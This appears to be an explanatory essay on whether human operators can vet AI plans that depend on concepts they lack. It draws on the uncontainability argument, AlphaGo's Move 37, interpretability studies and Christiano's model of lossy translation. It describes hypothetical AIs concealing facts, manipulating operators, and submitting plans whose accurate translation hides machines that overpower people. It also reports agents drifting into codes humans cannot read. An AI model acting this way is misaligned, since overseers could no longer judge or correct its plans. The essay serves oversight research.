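# Judging AI plans that depend on concepts people lack

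## What it means to lack the concepts to judge a plan

Many proposals for keeping capable AI systems under human control include some form of vetting, which means deciding whether a plan's consequences are acceptable before an AI carries it out. The AI drafts the plan, and a person, called the operator, reads it, asks questions, and approves or refuses it.

Vetting works only if the operator can tell from the description roughly what the plan will do. Sometimes the operator cannot, even though the description is complete and accurate, because the plan depends on a distinction or mechanism for which the operator has no concept. This concept gap differs from ordinary ignorance because the operator may not know what to ask.

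The usual example is an air conditioner. A person from the tenth century, asked how people a thousand years later would cool their houses, would understand the problem and might have decent ideas, such as building somewhere colder or leading a stream through the living room. They would not think of air conditioning, and even an exact blueprint of an air conditioner would give them no reason to expect a cooler house. The machine's motor compresses a vapour until it is hotter than the outdoor air, so it sheds heat outside and turns to liquid. The liquid then enters a stretch of low-pressure pipe, evaporates, and becomes cold enough to draw heat out of the room. To see this in the blueprint, the person would first have to learn how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a motor.

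Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this example into a definition. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can use facts we lack to form strategies that we would not recognise in advance as successful. Even if we were shown the exact strategy, we would not expect it to work until someone told us those facts. Cognitive uncontainability without the word "strong" is a weaker condition, in which we cannot keep all of the agent's options in mind. A chess novice cannot predict a strong program's moves but can follow each one once it is played, because the novice knows the rules, whereas the tenth-century reader lacks the equivalent knowledge. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI does not have to be cleverer than people to surprise them, since even a fairly weak system may search a region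 of possibilities that people handle badly.

A world model is the set of possible states and causal rules that a person or an AI uses to predict what will happen. The tenth-century reader's world model includes hot and cold things, running water and shade, but no electric current and no rule linking a vapour's pressure to its temperature. Two world models have an ontology mismatch when they differ in the basic kinds of thing they contain. A plan is legible if the person or weaker system checking it can follow and test it. Legibility depends on the reader as well as the text, so the same plan could be legible to an engineer but not to a tenth-century builder.

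Yudkowsky's definition concerns whether a strategy would work, while an operator mostly worries about its side effects. The same missing knowledge prevents the operator from judging either well. Someone who cannot see why an air conditioner cools the house also cannot see that the heat ends up in the street, or think to ask what happens if a pipe leaks. Refusing every plan they don't expect to work is a poor rule for such an operator, because it rejects good plans along with bad ones.

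How often people should expect to meet a plan they lack the concepts to judge depends a good deal on the domain. *Rich domain*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, where Yudkowsky published much of this work, calls a domain "rich" if people cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily put absolute limits on what is possible in it. Human psychology is the standard example. It is complicated, much of it remains unmapped, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising. History also suggests that such limits are hard to set. People in the tenth century could not have set limits on what people in the twentieth would do, although both had the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws of nature.

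By contrast, people can rule out some outcomes in domains whose laws they know well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemical reactions very precisely and know how those rules arise from the underlying physics, so they can say with confidence that no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The absence of visitors from other stars is weaker evidence of a limit. It would be harder to explain if undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had been before, so it slightly suggests that even the most powerful possible agents cannot travel this way. Conclusions about small formal games are safer still, since even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

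Even for tic-tac-toe, Yudkowsky jokingly imagines a program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* makes the serious point in general form, which is that players of a game in the real world can also use options outside the game.

The lead-and-gold argument is sound, but it helps an operator less than one might hope. Well-established laws are useful for ruling out extreme outcomes, but operators usually have to judge more modest ones, which are much harder to settle from first principles. For example, pharmacologists accept all the laws of chemistry but still run trials to find out whether a new compound will damage the liver.

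Yudkowsky had in mind a task-directed AI (a "genie", in Nick Bostrom's vocabulary), which carries out orders of limited scope, each achievable with bounded effort, and can consult its user before and during the work. The running example in Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The user wants this done without poisonous paint, harm to people who stand between the painter and the car, or self-replicating machines that carry on after the last car is painted. The AI should also ask before it develops any new technology for the job. Yudkowsky's *Safe plan identification and verification* (March 2016) combines these difficulties into one problem. The user must convey enough for the AI to identify outcomes in which the task is complete, the AI must find a way to reach such an outcome without bad side effects, and the user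 must be able to confirm through a series of further questions that the plan is all right. The user can't confirm this if the plan depends on concepts they lack. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* accordingly lists "effable optimization", which it describes as the opposite of cognitive uncontainability, among the problems still to solve.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments on that page that the operator had to be present at all. Christiano argued that consulting a person on every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical, and that an AI could instead predict what the person would say and act on the prediction. Yudkowsky worried that a powerful search for plans the person would approve might find one that the person would approve by mistake and that would kill them. Prediction does not seem to help with concept gaps. If the tenth-century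 reader could not understand the blueprint, a perfect prediction of that reader's response would contain no information about the air conditioner. Christiano made another remark in the same exchange that bears more directly on this problem. The relevant ability, Christiano said, is that of people working together with other AI systems, which means an operator could have help reading the blueprint.

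### Four reasons a plan can be hard to judge

People often say they "can't follow" a plan, and the phrase covers at least four situations that call for quite different help.

Sometimes a plan is hard to judge only because it is long. Suppose a city asks an AI to retime its traffic lights and gets back forty thousand instructions like "lengthen the green phase at this junction by two seconds after four o'clock". Nobody will read them all carefully, but a traffic engineer can understand any one of them, and can understand their total effect once somebody adds it up. The city can judge this plan without any new concepts if it has enough time, enough people to share the reading, or a simulator.

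A plan can also rest on a fact that nobody on the operator's side knows, even though they have the concepts to understand it. Around 1930, for example, manufacturers began to adopt chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants, largely because the older ones were toxic or flammable. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Chemists worked this out only in the 1970s, but a chemist in 1930 would have understood it at once if told. An operator in this position needs the fact and a reason to believe it, such as a measurement or an experiment. The operator could even have thought to ask, without help, whether the gas reacts with anything in the upper atmosphere.

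People in the tenth century who were shown a plan for an air conditioner would lack the concepts to understand it, but they could learn them. At first, "An electric motor drives the compressor" would contain two terms that meant nothing to them. They would need lessons, probably with demonstrations, until they could use the ideas on their own, for instance to predict what would happen if the pipe cracked. Such lessons take time, and during them the operator depends on the teacher's choice of what to explain.

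The border between a missing fact and a missing concept is not sharp, and the air conditioner is more or less a borderline case. Someone could tell a tenth-century smith in ordinary words that compressing air warms it, and the smith could check this with a pump. Electric current is harder to explain because the smith would need to learn several ideas in the right order before any of them is useful. Yudkowsky's definition covers both cases, since it mentions only "further facts". A rough test is whether one true sentence, with evidence for it, would let the operator predict what the plan will do. If the sentence would itself need explaining, the operator is missing a concept.

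Finally, a plan might need a concept that people could never grasp. The philosopher McGinn gave the standard definition of this possibility in 1989. He called a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Closure varies by species, so a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot, and we may grasp what a monkey cannot. A chimpanzee in an air-conditioned room could perhaps learn which button makes the room cold, but no amount of teaching would get it to understand the relation between pressure and temperature. Nobody can give an example of a concept closed to humans, because they would have to grasp the concept to do so. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy applies the idea to AI, calling a decision incomprehensible if no human could completely understand a fully accurate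 explanation of it.

Philosophers disagree about whether human minds are closed to anything. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) list McGinn, Chomsky, Fodor and Nagel as defenders of closure. In *Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure*, they argue that McGinn uses "understanding" in two senses. People might be able to represent the correct answer to a question without being able to grasp it psychologically, so a failure to grasp it does not show that the answer lies beyond human science. Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel criticize the comparison with animals. Demircioğlu (2016) defends it in *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*, distinguishing closure that involves language from closure that does not and arguing that their objection does not affect the second kind. If that argument holds, it establishes only that human closure is possible, not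 that any AI's plan will actually need a closed concept. Limits on human memory and attention do not show this either, because people have always got round such limits with paper, instruments and each other. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states the optimistic conjecture that people with enough time, good concise explanations and suitable tools could come to understand AI systems.

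Vlerick and Boudry's distinction matters in practice because people who can represent an answer without grasping it may be able to check it mechanically, line by line, with no sense of why it is true. An explanation would not help an operator facing a closed concept, who would have to rely on a check like this, on tests, or on the AI's past record, or else refuse the plan.

To the operator, though, a closed concept and a learnable one look much the same. Someone who has spent a week on a plan without understanding it cannot tell whether a second week would be enough. And if the decision is due this afternoon, a concept that takes five years to learn is no more useful than a closed one. The philosophical dispute therefore matters less for a single decision than for deciding whether to set up the school.

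Deliberate concealment is a separate problem from a concept gap. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists strong uncontainability as one property of a powerful AI, and concealing facts from its operators and psychologically manipulating them as others. If an honest twentieth-century engineer took a blueprint back to the tenth century and answered every question truthfully, people there would still lack the concepts to judge it. A swindler, meanwhile, can hide a trap in a plan that uses only familiar concepts. Making an AI perfectly honest would therefore not close the gap, though a gap does give a dishonest AI more ways to hide things.

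### Move 37

In one well-documented case, experts misjudged an AI's choice and later came to understand it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London laboratory DeepMind to play the board game Go, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the recollections of two people from DeepMind. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made an error. Marc Lanctot, who was in the London office, recalls that a colleague narrating the games, Lucas Baker, stopped talking for a moment,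 and that the room spent the next hour or two unsure what the move was for. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

The rarity of a move is weak evidence that people lack the concept behind it. Google, DeepMind's owner, reported after the match that a human player would have chosen the move about one time in ten thousand, and people often repeat the figure as a measure of how alien the move was. But the same report gives the same odds for move 78 in the fourth game, which was played by a human, Lee, and led to his only win.

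The way the experts went wrong is better evidence. They understood the description of Move 37, since "shoulder hit on the fifth line" is ordinary Go vocabulary. But they apparently lacked a sense of when such a move is worth playing, so they judged it a mistake. Noam Brown, who led the work on the poker program Libratus, describes something similar in the same collection. Libratus made bets many times the size of the pot, a tactic strong players had long ignored because they associated it with bad players. An operator who lacks the concepts to judge a plan may therefore be confidently wrong about it rather than puzzled by it.

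People came to understand the move later, and Silver describes it as now part of Go knowledge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, use it as their example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for a change across the profession. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the win rate after each move with the win rate after the best alternative. The quality of play was comparatively flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

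The players might simply have memorised the machines' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. About 60 percent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. So did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 percent of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before, and replies to an opponent who had just departed from the machine's line. Memorisation cannot explain all of these improvements. One weakness of the study is that it uses a program to judge the moves, and many of the players had been training with similar programs; *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes such programs as ubiquitous in serious study since 2016. Still, KataGo is far stronger than any person, and its win rates are about as good a measure as anyone has. The results concern play in general and do not isolate what anyone learned from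 Move 37, but they make it likely that professionals could learn at least some of the concepts they lacked in 2016, and that doing so took years of practice with the machines.

Nobody had to approve Move 37. A panel of professionals with a veto might well have rejected it, and AlphaGo would have lost a winning idea. Approving the move without understanding it would have risked one game of Go. The rules of Go decide the winner by an exact count, which is the same whether or not anyone can explain why the stones ended up where they did. Hassabis makes a related point in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, where he calls Go an "objective" art because anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but a move is creative only if it is also effective. The count also covers everything at stake, since moves have no side effects off the board.

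Dharna and colleagues contrast this with goals that people can state only roughly. When an AI pursues a score that is a proxy for what its designers want, the kind of search that found Move 37 can find ways to score well while defeating the score's purpose. An operator who vets a plan for a city's water supply faces this problem. No rule determines whether the side effects were acceptable, the evidence may arrive years after the plan is approved, and the city cannot start over as a Go player can.

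## Whether AI systems use concepts that people do not have

Operators would rarely face a concept gap if AI systems ended up with much the same concepts as people. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks they mostly will. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different minds studying the same world settle on much the same concepts, because the world's structure makes some ways of summarising it more useful than others. For example, a gas has far too many molecules to track one by one, but a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and volume summarise nearly everything about them that matters at a distance. Any mind that needs to predict how a gas behaves therefore has a reason to find those quantities.

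In a 2022 list of the ways AI could go fatally wrong, Yudkowsky called an AI's thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doubted that much inside GPT-3, an early language model, would translate into human thought. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of their disagreements about AI to how alien an AI's concepts would be, and gives Yudkowsky's view a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically right.

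Wentworth also considers what would follow for oversight if the hypothesis failed badly. If nobody could translate human concepts into an AI's internal terms without losing what those concepts depend on, the AI couldn't have human values. It also couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. Tools for reading its internals would find rough correlations at best, and these would break down in new situations. Corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let people correct the AI or shut it down, would be possible only if the concept were so natural that even a very alien mind had it. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever it classed as human, which might not include us. Wentworth thinks a 99 percent chance of doom would be a reasonable estimate in that world. He admits that this version is oversimplified, and that in a more realistic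 failure a translation would exist but be extremely long, so instilling it in the AI would take great precision.

The extreme version, in which an AI shares no concepts with people, also conflicts with its own premises. Such an AI could not learn from human textbooks, so it would have to redo science by slow experiment, and it would be bad at manipulating people it did not understand. A partial mismatch is more interesting to debate, and Yudkowsky describes one in his reply under Wentworth's post. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, such as "easy to understand". Easiness is not a property of the environment alone, so an AI that never experiences effort may have no such category. It might instead sort problems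 by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky thinks human values and corrigibility both depend heavily on the mind that holds them.

A plan usually involves concepts from all along this range. If Yudkowsky is right, an operator reading an AI's plan for a cooling system would share the AI's concept of a boiling point, but might not share its way of grouping the available actions. The operator would be even less likely to share its idea of which side effects are minor, though that is what the operator most needs to know.

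Other commenters objected. One pointed out that two people also differ in what they mean by "be helpful", which makes the problem one of degree. Another argued that an AI good at predicting people would have to represent their values fairly explicitly, since treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. That commenter thought researchers might be able to find those values inside the AI, but did not expect the AI to share them. Yudkowsky guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether training can aim an AI at a chosen goal, even when the right concept is available. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect training to do this either. So it is unclear how much of their wider disagreement the hypothesis accounts for.

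### Concepts people could learn and concepts they could not

Wentworth is mainly concerned with getting human concepts into the AI, but an operator vetting a plan needs the AI's concepts translated into human ones. The set definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* helps distinguish the two problems. If M is the set of concepts a machine understands and H is the set its human interpreter understands, then M \ H is the set of concepts the machine has and the person lacks. The person could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. The others are "alien concepts", which matter to the machine's computation but which no translation can convey to a human.

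Wentworth's hopes for alignment depend on most human concepts (H) being among the AI's concepts (M), so that the AI can represent what people want. An operator can hope to follow every plan only if all of M is also in H. The first condition can hold without the second. A twentieth-century engineer has practically every concept that a tenth-century reader has about heat and cold, but the reader still cannot judge the engineer's blueprint. Both conditions would hold if the strongest form of the natural abstraction hypothesis were true, since all minds would arrive at the same concepts. But some minds may arrive centuries later than others. People in the tenth century lived among gases all their lives without arriving at the modern concept of pressure.

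The concepts behind the air conditioner belong to M \ H, but they are not alien concepts, which correspond to the ones McGinn would call closed to us. The same paper separates the claim that all sufficiently large learning systems acquire the same concepts from the weaker claim that people could learn any concept such a system acquires. The natural abstraction hypothesis belongs with the stronger claim. If it fails, the weaker claim may still be true, in which case operators could close the gap with enough teaching. The weaker claim is the paper's optimistic conjecture, for which it offers no proof.

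### Counting distinctions

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether language models already use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these "xeno-representations" and first distinguish them from three other things people mean when they call AI alien, none of which requires a concept people lack. An AI can be far better than people at tasks they recognise. It can have alien goals that people could still describe. It can also produce ideas that no human research community was likely to think of but that scientists would understand once they read them. For the 1930 chemist, the idea that refrigerants destroy ozone would be an example of this third kind.

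The definition is broader than that of an alien concept. Pierucci and colleagues include distinctions that people currently have no concept for, and they hope that researchers will eventually understand some of them.

One argument that AI systems could use concepts people lack starts from activations. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a neural network's internal state at one point in its processing. Any set of possible activations defines the property of being in that set. "The model is representing Paris" might be one such property, but most of the sets are arbitrary. If there are N possible activations, there are 2ᴺ properties. A description is a finite string of symbols. If N were infinite, Cantor's theorem would imply that there are more properties than descriptions, so some properties would have no description. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so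 N is finite. One could then describe any property by listing the activations in its set, but for most properties the list would be impractically long.

Even a simple system can have far more properties than there are short descriptions. Ten light switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Each set of states counts as a property, so the switches have 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. A keyboard with 100 symbols can produce only about 10²⁰⁰ different texts of up to 100 characters, so almost none of these properties can have a description that short. But light switches have no concepts, so having such properties does not show that a system uses concepts people lack.

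The argument has no link to the properties that a trained network uses, as Pierucci and colleagues accept. They count something as a representation only if it is stable and plays a part in the model's computation, and they leave it to experiment whether any such representation lies outside human concepts. The idealised version of the argument does not apply to trained networks, because a trained network is a finite file of numbers. Any distinction it computes therefore has a finite description, namely the file and a rule for reading it. That description may be useless to a person. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* observes that a complete trace of a network's calculation is always available and amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but is seldom a good explanation. The blueprint in the tenth century had the same defect. An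 operator cares less about whether a description exists than about whether it is short and uses concepts they have.

### Finding a representation before naming it

A more useful part of the same paper separates finding a representation from interpreting it. For example, researchers who already had the concept of refusal found a direction in language models' activations that is tied to refusing requests. Removing this direction makes a model refuse much less, and adding it makes the model refuse more. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting without a concept. Researchers would look for a pattern that recurs across many inputs, alter it, and measure whether the model's behaviour changes more than it does after a random alteration of the same size. They would try to interpret the pattern only after this test. If its effects were repeatable but every attempt to name it gave weak or inconsistent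 results, the pattern would be a candidate xeno-representation.

Nobody has yet reported a xeno-representation by this method, and the examples in the paper are hypothetical. The mildest is a pattern that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter, which people could describe completely once they noticed it. Pierucci and colleagues attribute the lack of findings to how researchers search. Most methods start from a human label and look for its counterpart in the network, so they find familiar concepts whether or not unfamiliar ones are present. Even natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, which connect internal activity to words, favour what words can express. This bias is a fair reason not to treat the lack of findings as evidence against xeno-representations, though it isn't evidence that they exist. A better investigator might also be able to name a pattern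 that others could not.

Still, a pattern that nobody can name might be of some use to an operator. Suppose engineers found that one such pattern usually becomes active before an AI deletes backups. The operator could delay any plan drafted while the pattern was active, without knowing what the pattern meant. But this works only for effects that somebody has thought to measure.

### Human concepts in a chess model

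Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts inside a chess network with 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The network plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They chose six concepts from human strategy, such as control of the centre and the knight outpost, a knight deep in enemy territory with a pawn guarding it. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, to tell positions that showed a concept from positions that did not. The training data paired the two kinds of position, so guessing would be right about half the time.

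The network processes a position in 18 layers. In layers 2 and 5, the best probes were right about 80 to 85 percent of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, where 50 percent is no better than chance. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network shifts from human concepts towards alien ones as it gets closer to choosing a move.

The low scores in deep layers may have a more ordinary explanation. Two of the three kinds of probe read the activation only at the place that holds the move under consideration. In late layers, that place mainly has to carry what the network needs for its final evaluation of the move, so the network may have used a concept such as the knight outpost earlier and then discarded it. The high scores in early layers are also open to doubt. For example, a probe might detect one of the six concepts, advancing the pawns on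 the left side of the board, just from the squares named in the move. The third kind of probe read the whole position, but it did worse than the other two even in early layers, so we can learn little from its failure in deep ones.

The team also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions, which Lomasov and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. They report a drop of 10 to 20 percent, but the accuracies they list fall by about 1 to 12 percentage points. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy fell from 84 to 72 percent. The network plays much worse at Chess960, so it probably handles these positions less well. But some of the drop may come from the probes, because they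 were trained only on standard positions.

None of this identifies a concept that people lack. The team tested for six human concepts and found them harder to read in deep layers, but did not show what, if anything, had replaced them. The team also did not alter any activations to see whether the network's choice of move depended on them. AlphaZero offers better evidence that a chess program can have concepts its human opponents lack, since researchers extracted some and taught them to grandmasters.

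### Right answers from the wrong rules

Language models can state a rule in words, so researchers can compare their concepts with people's more directly. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues asked three models for both the finished grid and the rule, then sorted the rules by hand. Some rules matched the concept the designers had in mind, some fitted the examples without using that concept, and some were wrong.

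OpenAI's o3 got 76 percent of the grids right with the puzzles in text form and programming tools available, compared with 73 percent for people. But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 percent for people. The true human figure could be higher, because the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be close to o3's.

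The unintended rules are odd but quite easy to understand. In one puzzle the right answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, put their code numbers in order and take the second smallest. This fitted the examples and happened to give the correct answer. People understand counting and sorting, but most would find this a silly way to solve the puzzle. The models had a reason to think of it that people lacked, because they received the grids as tables of digits, with a number for each colour, while people saw pictures. Nobody has tested whether people given the digits would take the same shortcuts.

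The study shows models choosing different concepts from the ones people would choose, but they are all concepts people have. It was poorly suited to finding concepts people lack, since a model asked for a rule in English can only give one that English can express. The finished grid did match the stated rule in over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. This is somewhat reassuring, because we would expect more mismatches if the models had relied mainly on a concept that English cannot express.

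A shortcut of this kind could still mislead an operator. A plan to "remove the least important records" might rely on a rule about file numbers that worked in every past case. The operator lacks a fact rather than a concept, so asking for the exact rule is a sensible remedy.

Those three models are now old. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 1,600 new puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. They used only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which trail the strongest commercial systems. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. The models apparently often found a rule that worked for some grids and failed on others. Too few examples seem a likelier cause of this than unfamiliar concepts.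 A much smaller network completely solved 2 percent of the puzzles when trained on three examples of each, and 58 percent when trained on 24.

Mondorf and colleagues examined the models' internal activations instead of sorting the models' rules as Beger and colleagues had. They measured how often two puzzles with the same label had more similar activations than two with different labels, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the score reached 73 percent for labels that named the operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object. It was 65 percent for the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside and outside". The network thus seems to group puzzles differently from the people who designed them, though by categories with ordinary English names. The comparison has the bias that Pierucci and colleagues complain of, because the researchers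 supplied all the labels. They also found only a correlation, and have not shown that the model relies on these groupings to solve the puzzles.

### When machines agree with each other

Another way to test for natural abstractions is to compare networks that were trained separately. Researchers usually compare which inputs each network treats as similar. If two networks both place "dog" closer to "wolf" than to "truck", and agree on thousands of other comparisons, their internal representations of the world probably have much the same structure. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they tend towards one shared statistical picture of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text.

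Gröger, Wen and Brbić later corrected the similarity scores for model size, since larger models can score higher because of their size alone. According to Pierucci and colleagues, this correction greatly weakened the evidence that models agree on the overall arrangement of concepts, but agreement about which concepts are close together held up. For example, two networks may both place "dog" next to "wolf" but differ in how they place animals as a group relative to vehicles. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest view the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

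Some of the agreement extends to people. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that models trained on different languages develop shared structure, and suggests that people who learn different languages do too, because much of their environment is similar. For instance, many cultures have similar families, so they may form similar concepts of a parent. This supports Wentworth's view for everyday concepts. But these models learned from human writing, so we would expect them to have human concepts. An operator is more likely to have trouble understanding a concept that an AI didn't get from human writing, such as one it formed while designing a catalyst.

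In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) doubt that there is a single best representation of the world for all systems to converge on. "Umwelt" is the biological term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet markings on flowers but cannot see red, and a larger brain would not make it perceive the world as people do. Bosch and colleagues argue that systems share representations where they share senses, goals and surroundings, and differ where these differ. Many of the differences are systematic, whereas under the Platonic view they should look like random error that fades as models improve. Image classifiers, for example, have tended to rely on texture where people rely on shape, and better performance does not always make a model more similar to the human brain. On this account, an operator should expect to share an AI's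 concepts in some domains and not in others, depending on how the AI learned them.

Even complete agreement between machines would not make their concepts understandable to people. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could converge on the same distinction while people had no adequate way to describe it. Two refrigeration engineers agree about pressure and temperature, but their agreement would not help a tenth-century reader understand either concept. If capable systems converge on the best available picture of the world, and the human picture is not the best available, their concepts might become less like people's as they become more alike. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* predicts that unshared concepts will matter less as systems grow, if all large enough systems learn the same ones. That would help operators only if people have converged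 on those concepts too.

Machines can also come to agree because training rewards them for it. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments by Kottur and colleagues in which AI agents had to communicate to complete a shared task. The agents invented codes that gave almost perfect results but that people found hard to interpret. In work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, even agents that had first learned to communicate in ordinary language drifted away from it once training rewarded only success at the task. Their messages still worked between the agents, but keeping them close to human language required extra constraints in training.

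## How translating a plan into human terms can drop what matters

An operator who does not share an AI's concepts has to judge a translation of its plan. Every sentence of the translation can be true, and the translation can still omit what makes the plan dangerous. In 2021 Christiano described a small mathematical model of this problem. He expected the same difficulty to arise in more realistic settings, though he did not think human minds work as they do in the model.

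### Two world models and a map between them

The human world model has four parts, written (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of possible trajectories. A trajectory is a whole sequence of events, such as a list of solid objects and how each one moves over time. P gives every trajectory a probability. It covers beliefs about how things start out (cars are probably on roads, and fish are probably in the sea) and how they change (most objects roughly obey Newton's laws). Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O maps each trajectory to the observation it would produce.

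A person who watches a video ω can discard every trajectory that would not have produced it and work out how probable the remaining ones are. The result is P(s | O(s) = ω), the probability of trajectory s given that the observation was ω. The model also needs a function called Answer, which takes a question and a set of probabilities over human trajectories and returns a reply in ordinary language. If the question is whether there is a cat in the room, the reply might be that there was one a moment ago but it has probably left. An ideal reasoner with the human world model would answer a question q like this:

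HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The AI has a world model of its own, (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Ω is the same because the AI and the person watch the same cameras, but everything else can differ. The AI's trajectories might contain no trees, because it sorts plants in another way, and no solid objects, because it tracks small parts that can drift from one thing to another. To answer a question about trees, it needs a map from its own trajectories to human ones. This map is the correspondence, c: S′ → S. It might group small parts into objects, or assign each plant to its human category. With c in hand, the AI can answer as we would want it to:

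IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here the AI first uses its own world model to infer what is probably happening. Then c translates each of the AI's trajectories into a human one, adding up the probabilities of any that become the same human trajectory, and Answer puts the result into words. For a plan nobody has carried out yet, the AI would do the same calculation, assuming somebody carries it out.

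### What the map throws away

If the AI distinguishes more trajectories than people do, the translation c must map at least two of them to the same human trajectory, and nobody can tell from the result which one was translated. Christiano's example is an AI that models bacteria, used by people who have never heard of them. The AI's model specifies which bacteria live in Alice's lungs. The translation says only that Alice is sick, and in the people's own world model sickness comes and goes unpredictably. If they lacked even the concept of sickness, her coughing would seem random to them. Christiano adds that real people are more flexible, since they can at least think that something odd is making Alice cough without knowing what.

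His more worrying example is a plan that involves building tiny machines of a kind people have no concept of. When c translates the early part of the plan, people seem to be in control of events. In fact, the machines could easily overpower them, and computers built from the machines are deciding what happens next. An operator who asks whether people are still in control may get the wrong answer. The operator may also get the wrong answer when asking whether people are safe and free to think things over, since the machines may be influencing their thinking too.

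Suppose an AI offers two plans for a farming region. The AI distinguishes four possible outcomes for the next harvest, while people distinguish only healthy crops from failing ones.

| Outcome in the AI's world model | Human translation | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines, healthy crops | Healthy | 0.98 | 0 |
| Dormant machines, healthy crops | Healthy | 0 | 0.59 |
| Active machines, crops that still look healthy | Healthy | 0 | 0.40 |
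| Failing crops | Failing | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The translation gives plan A a 98 percent chance of healthy crops and plan B a 99 percent chance. Both figures are correct, and an operator who wants healthy crops will choose B.

Now suppose that active machines ruin the soil within ten years half the time, and that crops that start out healthy stay healthy in all other cases. Plan B's chance of healthy crops after ten years is 0.59 plus half of 0.40, or 79 percent, while plan A's is still 98 percent. A much smaller risk of ruined soil would also reverse the ranking. If active machines ruin the soil with probability p, plan B's chance is 0.99 − 0.40p, which is lower than plan A's when p is more than 2.5 percent.

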